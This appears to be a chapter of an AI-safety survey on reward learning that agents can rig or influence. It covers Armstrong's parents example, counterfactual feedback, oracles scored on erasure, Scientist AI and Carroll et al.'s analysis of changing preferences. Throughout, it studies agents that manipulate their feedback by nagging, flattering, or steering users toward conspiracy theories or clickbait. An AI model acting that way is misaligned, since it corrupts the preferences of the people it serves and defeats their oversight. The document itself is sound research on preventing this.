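P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The agent's actions affect only the last factor, its belief about which environment it is in. They can reveal the relevant facts but cannot change them.

Being unriggable is a weaker property. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h′, the sum

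Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent then cannot shift the expected result of its learning. Every uninfluenceable process has this property, because a Bayesian learner's beliefs about μ stay the same on average whatever it does next.

Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

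| What the parents would say | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, either one equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, either career equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the right career is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either one. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

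With independent answers, neither parent is more likely to favour banking, so the process is unriggable. To be uninfluenceable, it would also need a rule that assigns a reward function to every possible world, including the one where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that world, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. The rule would have to assign both reward functions to the same world, so no such rule exists.

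### Sacrificed reward and inverted goals

A riggable learner may knowingly choose a plan that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| Judged by | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| The banker's function | 9 | 10 |
| The doctor's function | 0 | 1 |
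| The function the child will learn | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because a reward of 9 as a banker is higher than a reward of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a certain sacrifice. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead an optimal agent to make one.

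An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. For example, suppose a coin decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads it plays white and earns reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns reward if black wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it then earns reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

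Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of environments. The chess agent's swap is therefore also optimal under some formally uninfluenceable process, although that process would tie odd mixtures of the two reward functions to how the coin would have landed. Uninfluenceability ensures that facts beyond the agent's control determine the reward function, but the designers still have to choose the right facts.

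### Feedback as evidence

One candidate is the reward function that the person really has in mind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, this function is a hidden variable θ. The agent tries to maximise it without ever observing it. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. A rating adds nothing to the agent's score and only changes its beliefs about θ, by Bayes' rule:

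P(θ | rating) ∝ P(rating | θ, state, action) · P(θ).

If an agent knows that people under pressure give good ratings regardless of what they want, it learns nothing from a good rating it extorts. Everitt and colleagues show that, under versions of the three assumptions behind present-objective scoring, the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for feedback is to make it more informative about θ.

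This depends on the first factor on the right, the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with given wishes will respond in a particular way. The agent never observes θ, so it cannot learn the likelihood from its data, and the designer has to supply it. A common choice is to assume that people are "Boltzmann rational", meaning they usually choose what serves their goal and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A person whom the agent has deceived or pressured may not behave that way.

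An invented example shows how a wrong likelihood brings the incentive back. An assistant gives equal odds to its user preferring short or long reports. According to the designer's likelihood, a user who prefers short reports approves a short one 90% of the time, and a user who prefers long reports approves it 30% of the time. An approval therefore raises the probability of "short" from 0.5 to 0.75, and a rejection lowers it to 0.125. If the likelihood is right, the assistant expects approval 60% of the time, and the average result is

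0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

Now suppose the assistant's world model has learned that 95% of users approve when nagged, whatever they prefer. If the likelihood doesn't account for nagging, the assistant expects nagging to raise the probability of "short" to about 0.72. Short reports are easier to write well, so it nags. The process has become riggable because the world model used to predict the ratings is inconsistent with the likelihood used to interpret them. A likelihood that accounted for nagging would leave the probability at 0.5.

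The opposite mistake is also possible. If the likelihood wrongly treats a sincere correction as uninformative, the agent will ignore it.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

People also give misleading feedback without any pressure, because they misunderstand what they are rating. In one early experiment, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose attributing the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the designers know that the evaluator believed the grasp had succeeded, they can conclude that the evaluator values grasping.

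Lang had earlier analysed evaluators who form probabilities over entire courses of events. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic and assume that people think in terms of features. Let λ_i be how strongly feature i is really present, ε_i how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and r_i how much the evaluator values it. Then

true value = Σ_i λ_i · r_i, and the evaluator's rating = Σ_i ε_i · r_i.

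If the designers know ε and λ, they can try to solve for r. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator rates pieces of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator sees none in any of the pieces. The ratings therefore contain no information about how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours them fits the ratings perfectly.

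In the example, the designers can fix this by adding a piece of code whose vulnerability the evaluator notices. Suppose the evaluator gives it −6 and gives 4 to the piece with the missed vulnerability, which otherwise has the same features. The difference shows that a vulnerability is worth −10, so the designers can correct that piece's value from 4 to −6 even though the evaluator never notices its vulnerability. More generally, the feedback determines the true value of every possible behaviour if the evaluator's beliefs together span all the combinations of features that can occur.

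No one has a list of the features an evaluator uses, but Lang and Forré show that a richer model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of large pretrained models. Their work is theoretical, and this suggestion is preliminary. Like Lang's earlier analysis, their work leaves out lasting changes in the evaluator, because it treats ε as a fixed function of what the evaluator sees.

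### Building counterfactual feedback

Counterfactual feedback needs no formula linking ratings to hidden wishes. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change the contents. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. But if it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing the contents itself.

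The method has three steps.

1. The designers choose a fixed policy, π_safe, that has little influence on the people giving feedback.
2. The agent predicts what would have happened under π_safe, including the feedback people would have given and the reward function that would have resulted.
3. The agent predicts the real consequences of each of its plans, scores them with the reward function from the second step, and picks the best plan.

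In the notation of uninfluenceable learning, the rule η becomes

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_safe, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable even if the original process ρ was riggable. For the invented assistant that can condition its user, π_safe could be honest help. Under that policy, the user would have kept their original standards. The assistant therefore helps honestly, because honest help scores higher by those standards.

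Everitt and colleagues draw the method as a twin network, a causal influence diagram with two copies of most nodes. In simplified form it contains two chains that end in the same reward:

- Actual world: action A → state S → reward
- Counterfactual world: π_safe → state S̃ → reward function Θ̃ → reward

The reward at each step is R(S; Θ̃), the counterfactual reward function applied to the actual state. The action affects the reward through S, but no path leads from the action to Θ̃. The user can still update the agent's real reward function, but this update affects the reward only by giving the agent information about Θ̃ that it uses to choose later actions.

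Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small grid version of the parents example. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if banking is right, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 if medicine is right, and each turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two reward functions equal weight. The father is nearer, but π_safe walks straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct function. The table shows the optimal values for a standard learner and a counterfactual one, both trained with Q-learning.

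| What the parents would say | Standard learner's plan | Its score by the function it learns | Its score by the correct function | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father, follow the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
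| The same career, either one equally likely | Ask the father, follow the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard learner still goes to ask her, because only hearing the answer changes its reward function. The counterfactual learner can predict her answer without asking, so it goes straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard learner avoids asking, since an answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. In these tiny worlds the agent can predict the counterfactual answer almost perfectly, so the results illustrate the theory but don't test its hardest requirement, which is making that prediction.

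### Choosing a baseline and predicting what it would have drawn

The baseline policy does not have to be a good one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it learns to give everyone a wristband. Its designers can instead base the reward on whether a guest would have a wristband if the robot checked everyone's ID. Checking every guest would be a nuisance, but the robot only has to predict what it would find. It then gives wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes are adults.

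However, the formula accepts any baseline, including a manipulative one, and even harmless baselines can lead to different results. In the grid where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", using "walk to the father" as π_safe makes medicine the correct career, and the best possible score drops from 9.9 to 0.9. The designers therefore decide whose opinion counts when they choose the route. A baseline that does nothing would avoid influencing people but give them little to judge.

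Nobody observes the counterfactual feedback, so predictions of it are hard to check. Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can learn how people respond from real experience if the same stable causal mechanisms operate in the real and counterfactual worlds. This learning becomes harder as the agent changes the people around it. An assistant whose data come mostly from users it has flattered must infer how users would have rated it without the flattery. If its estimate doesn't correct for the flattery, the assistant can steer the estimate by flattering more people, even though it cannot steer the true counterfactual feedback.

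The method can also ignore genuine corrections. Suppose an assistant starts copying a user's manager into emails, and the user tells it to stop. The user would never have given that instruction under a baseline that sends no emails, so a prediction that included only instructions given under the baseline would omit it. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* concludes that a policy counterfactual is unsuitable when people need to control the agent in the actual world.

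This is a trade-off, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if no one will change the learning process itself, as in the ignoring version of present-objective scoring. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it starts ignoring them.

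Under both direct learning and counterfactual feedback, the agent still has a reason to seek information. This is usually desirable, since an agent that is unsure what its user wants should ask. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it might also interrogate the user by force. Reading the user's private messages could also improve its estimate without changing their preferences. Uninfluenceability does not penalise such methods, so the reward function has to penalise them.

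### Oracles scored when nobody reads the answer

A designer can avoid predicting a counterfactual by occasionally making it happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this idea to an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world if people read its answers and act on them. In their design, a random "erasure event" E sometimes hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome F and scores the answer o. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

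I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the highest expected score to an answer equal to the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected outcome when nobody reads the answer. A manipulative message earns nothing, because it can influence people only in cases where the oracle gets no reward.

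Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-confirming, because a company's actual profit was 70% of what it would have earned without a published forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost exactly what each company would earn without a published forecast, so the forecasts that were published were consistently too low. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. If published forecasts had been scored, the best forecast for that company would have been 10.5, because publishing it would have raised the profit to 10.5.

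The design works only for questions whose answers the automatic system can check without anyone reading them. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment when an erasure occurs. People cannot get around this by asking a second oracle after an erasure, since the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) places the erasures only in the world model that the agent uses for planning. This avoids discarding real answers but again relies on a predicted counterfactual.

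### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People often want forecasts of events that their response to the forecast can change. For example, suppose that officials impose social distancing whenever a published forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid cases, and that distancing always prevents them. High and low forecasts then both prove wrong, because a high one triggers distancing and a low one does not. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses this example to argue for forecasting the result of each possible action. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

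A predictor can still affect which action people take by misreporting some of its conditional forecasts, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. For example, it might exaggerate the dangers of an action it wants people to avoid. If they avoid it, nobody can check the exaggeration against the outcome. The paper proposes zero-sum competition between predictors as a remedy.

Accuracy is not enough either when predictions influence outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can always achieve a strict form of calibration in this setting, but that the result can be a poor equilibrium. Some of these predictions match the outcomes they cause but explain none of the variation between cases.

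### Scientist AI: a world model without a planner

The Scientist AI programme of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues aims to build predictors that have no reason to steer anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a question-answering system based on a world model that generates causal explanations of data. The system computes the probabilities of answers. Like a planning agent, it has a world model, but it has no planner and no persistent goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

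The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. Direct measurements appear as facts, but most text appears as a record that a particular source made a claim. The truth of the claim is a hidden variable whose probability the Predictor estimates. Similarly, a five-star rating would establish that a user gave five stars but leave the quality of the answer uncertain. This approach resembles direct learning and, like it, depends on how the model links what people say to what is true. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the model will favor explanations in terms of facts, and they leave this assumption for future experiments to test.

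The main safeguard is "consequence-invariant" training. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by the system's developer, LawZero, illustrates the problem with a footballer who wants to predict a World Cup result. The footballer can make sure the prediction is right by predicting that their own team will lose and then playing badly. To remove this incentive, the developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after they release a prediction. They may add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, but may not select a version of the Predictor because its deployed forecasts came true.

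The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating the release of an answer as an intervention in its causal model. If several answers would each be self-fulfilling, a surrounding program called the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. The scaffold is therefore still choosing which future to bring about, but people can inspect the criteria it uses.

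The scaffold also compares releasing each answer with withholding it. For a harm H that the designers have specified, it uses the Predictor to estimate the log-odds of H in both cases, and it withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the log-odds by at least a threshold α. For example, an answer that raises the probability of H from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by about 1.1. Silence serves as the baseline here, as the harmless policy did earlier, and has a similar weakness because withholding a warning about a fire, for instance, is not harmless. Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a different analysis.

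The Predictor could still have learned to underestimate harm in a way that lets dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by

C_bad · R_shell.

The analysis groups possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a hundred million, the bound is 10%.

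The proof is simple algebra once C_bad exists, so the safety case depends on R_shell and C_bad both being small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which rarely arise by chance. The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards those errors directly. The training might still favour them indirectly, for instance if networks that predict well also tend to develop goals of their own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but do not measure C_bad for any real system. They also specify requirements for the program that separates facts from claims, but not a finished algorithm.

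Competition between developers could also work against consequence-invariance. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition as one way steering predictors might arise. If customers buy from whichever forecaster was right last year, they reward self-fulfilling predictions, even if no training run does.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers only the Predictor, not the agents that people might build on top of it. A scaffold that used the Predictor to rank plans by the user's later approval could still select plans that condition the user, even if the predictions were honest.

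## Formal analysis: what to optimise when the person's preferences can change

Uninfluenceable learning and counterfactual feedback both give the agent a reward function that its actions cannot alter. Choosing that function is harder if the person wants different things at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the rule.

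### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll and colleagues extend the ordinary Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward one, or DR-MDP:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the agent does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so an action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so the same transition can have different values under different cognitive states.

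Everitt and colleagues also used a changeable θ in their grid of rocks and diamonds, but there the designers knew which setting they intended. In a DR-MDP, every θ is a view the person could really come to hold.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over the whole interaction, including steps when the person is in a state other than θ. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person can reach. Treating θ as part of the state of the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which θ evaluates each step. Once the designers have decided, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP and solve it by standard methods.

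Influence is defined against a baseline, the inaction policy π_noop, under which the system does nothing. Over H steps, a policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person's preferences, compared with a baseline of inaction. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects that don't raise the agent's score. Inaction is harder to define for a news feed, which has to show something, than for an assistant, which can stay silent. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

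### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system does nothing.

| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

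In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced, he wants the system always to show it. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, meaning that Bob evaluates each step with the preferences he has at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing yields a total reward of 10H. Showing conspiracy theories throughout yields −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing yields more, with 20 against 0. Over three steps, showing conspiracy theories yields more, with 100 against 30, although natural Bob would value those three steps at −300.

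Defending this result on the grounds that Bob gains more than he loses assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 points from natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such comparisons are meaningful. Letting natural Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer does not help either. If he could change his −100 to −1,000, influenced Bob could change his 100 to 10,000, and the two would go on outbidding each other.

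Maximising real-time reward can even lead to a plan that the person would reject in every cognitive state. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing is worth 5 to the person in their original state and influencing them is worth 0. In the influenced state, the values are 25 and 20. Both reward functions therefore favour doing nothing at every step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns a total real-time reward of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The agent influences the person only because both actions earn more reward in the influenced state.

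### Holding people to their first wishes

An alternative is to evaluate every step by the reward function the person had at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, a system that maximises this initial reward never shows him conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovers, the system tries to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, ignoring what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

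Maximising a person's initial reward can also lead a system to change that person's preferences. In the "writer's curse", an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will dislike the life and value it at −10 per step. An assistant that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one throughout the interaction. The change in his preferences is a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted. Because the assistant's objective ignores his later dislike, making that dislike stronger can make the outcome arbitrarily bad when each step is judged by the preferences he holds at the time.

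Present-objective scoring avoids part of this problem. The "ignoring" agent, which replans whenever the reward function changes, would push Derek towards poetry while he was ambitious and stop once he had come to hate it, but by then it would already have changed him.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and liken six of them to existing practices or proposals. In the table below, R(θ, t) is short for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which is how much the person in state θ values step t. For each objective, the agent maximises the expected value of the quantity shown.

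| Objective | Quantity or condition | Similar practice or proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning | Rewards changing people into more generous judges |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | RLHF, with each word fragment as a step | Ignores every view but the last |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Learning a reward model first, then optimising it over long interactions | Lock-in, and the writer's curse |
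| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given π_noop) · R(θ, t) | Penalties on induced preference shifts | Gives up on improving people's natural development, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), allowing only policies that leave the person's development as it would be under π_noop | None (new in the paper) | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Most deployed recommenders; RLHF, with each reply as a step | Clickbait, and lower capability |
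| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | Correcting for cognitive biases; extrapolating what idealised people would want | Someone has to choose θ*, and the agent may lead the person away from it |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | At least as good as π_noop for every θ, and not improvable for one θ without loss to another | None (new in the paper) | Often permits only inaction |

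RLHF appears twice because its place depends on what counts as a step. A language model writes its reply in fragments called tokens. If each token is a step, the evaluator judges the whole reply after reading it, with whatever preferences the reply has left them with. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes an assistant that is asked to book a table at a full restaurant and persuades the user to want a different one. The user gets a table and gives a thumbs-up. If the entire reply is one step, the same training is myopic, because the model gains nothing from the user's reactions to later replies.

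These similarities hold only under idealised conditions. For example, the system must be able to infer the person's cognitive state from what it observes, and different people must change in the same ways. Otherwise the learned reward function is an unplanned mixture of the reward functions of many people in many cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues compare optimising this mixture to optimising a privileged reward that nobody chose deliberately.

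Natural-shift reward resembles counterfactual feedback with inaction as the harmless policy. It allows for changes people would undergo anyway, and Carroll and others tested a version of it in a 2022 simulation of recommender systems. It still leads to the writer's curse, because without the assistant Derek would have stayed ambitious and wanted to be a poet.

The next table shows what a system does under each objective when Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious, and a news reader starts out trusting their feed. The table leaves out privileged reward because its result depends on which θ* is chosen.

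| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows conspiracy theories (three or more steps) | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Shows conspiracy theories | Makes him a poet | News |
| Initial | Does nothing | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Does nothing | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Does nothing | Leaves him alone | News |
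| Myopic | Does nothing | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Does nothing | Leaves him alone | News |

The two objectives that avoid bad influence in all three cases do so by choosing the baseline every time. But ParetoUD does not always lead to inaction. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in every state considers staying stuck the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore requires the system to encourage one of the two careers, but does not determine which.

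All of this assumes that the designers know every reward function the person could have and how each action would change the person. In practice they would have to learn both. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the choice between objectives remains difficult even with perfect knowledge.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Some researchers recommend short optimisation horizons to prevent manipulation, while others have found cases where a longer horizon removes it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

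- **Which kinds of influence are possible.** An agent trained over fewer than N steps cannot carry out influence that takes N steps.
- **Which kinds are worthwhile.** Influence often costs reward at first, and a longer horizon leaves more time to recover the cost. In Bob's case this takes three steps.
- **Which long-term costs are visible.** Some influence pays off immediately and does damage later. A short horizon hides the damage from the agent.

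All three effects appear in one of their numerical examples, in which the agent maximises real-time reward. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Changing the person takes two steps, and the agent loses 10 on each. Afterwards it earns 9, then 8, then 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Do nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
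| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Do nothing |

With a horizon of 1, the agent cannot change the person. It has an incentive to do so only for horizons from 6 to 15. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a long horizon guarantees an incentive for influence. It covers finite, deterministic settings in which the person has two possible states, θ_A at the start and θ_B after a particular influence action, and can never return to θ_A. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step when the agent follows π forever from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial world state, s_B the world state just after the influence action, and Π_A the set of policies that never take that action. If some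 policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all π_A in Π_A and ε is positive, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

In words, if a changed person can yield a higher average reward than an unchanged one, a system that maximises real-time reward will change the person when the horizon is long enough. The system gives up a fixed amount of reward to make the change, while the gain grows with every step. The invented assistant from the first section meets the condition, because a conditioned user yields 9 per step and an honestly treated one yields 6. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. It also doesn't cover cases where the two averages are equal, and Carroll and colleagues construct one in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

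Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system does nothing. Experiments on real people have found both lasting and temporary changes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shift persisted for 14 days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a smaller effect that had receded by the next task. A conversation of at most ten minutes, in which the AI neither named nor argued for any values, moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than a non-interactive control. A system could still exploit a temporary change by renewing it, as Bob's system does at every step.

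### Why a short horizon is no cure

Clickbait is the standard example of harmful influence that a short horizon encourages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives 5 for an ordinary news story and 7 for clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the reader is permanently disillusioned and gives 1 for news and 0 for clickbait. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait. One that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait totals 12, while clickbait followed by news totals 8.

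That second recommender still plans to show clickbait at the second step, when there is no later step at which it could lose the reader's trust. If the interaction ends there, it shows the clickbait. If the interaction continues and the recommender makes a new two-step plan at each step, it postpones the clickbait indefinitely.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to capture the downsides of clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make viewing addictive. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and leave open whether deployed recommenders find such strategies.

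It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video for its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Choosing one video at a time looks myopic, but the prediction depends on what the system will recommend next. Developers who repeatedly deploy such a system, collect new data and retrain the predictor are carrying out policy iteration, a form of reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions and a stable environment, this process converges on the policy that is best for the entire session. The system's effective horizon is therefore as long as the horizon of the longest-term measure it predicts.

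### Whose preferences count

The paper's personal trainer example is mathematically identical to Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. No rule based only on these values can permit nudging Diana while forbidding the conversion of Bob.

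A natural reply is that the model omits facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether the system deceived anyone. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model is incomplete, but doubt that designers could identify every relevant fact and obtain people's judgements on it. For example, a social media feed can influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and designers would need judgements on each kind of influence.

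Philosophers have debated similar choices within a single life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses the "present-aim theory", which says it is rational to act on one's current aims, and the "self-interest theory", which says one should do what is best for one's life as a whole. Carroll and colleagues liken the present-aim theory to initial reward, especially for an agent that keeps replanning. The self-interest theory doesn't correspond to any of their objectives, because it leaves open who decides what is best. Parfit had argued in 1982 that people cannot evaluate their lives from outside time, because they make every evaluation at a particular moment in their lives.

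Later writers disagree about whether a rational choice is possible here. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul doubt it for decisions that transform the person, because such decisions change the values the person would use to make them. Richard Pettigrew answers in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people can take a weighted average of what their different selves value. With fixed weights, this would favour showing Bob conspiracy theories once influenced Bob had more than about 35% of the weight. The method makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reassess their weights at each decision may make inconsistent plans.

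Two proposed tests for nudges do not use weights. Paul and Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves afterwards. Bob's conversion passes this test, since Bob is delighted after being influenced. Pettigrew requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. That test rules out Bob's conversion, but also Diana's nudges. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every state the person could reach.

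### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Another approach is to judge a change in preferences by how it came about. Two people might become vegetarians, one after months of reading and argument that she could have broken off at any time, the other after joining a group that cut him off from his friends and kept him short of sleep. Their new values are the same, but he had much less control over the change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Optimising initial reward can prevent legitimate changes by locking people into their initial values, and optimising real-time reward can cause illegitimate ones, as in Bob's case.

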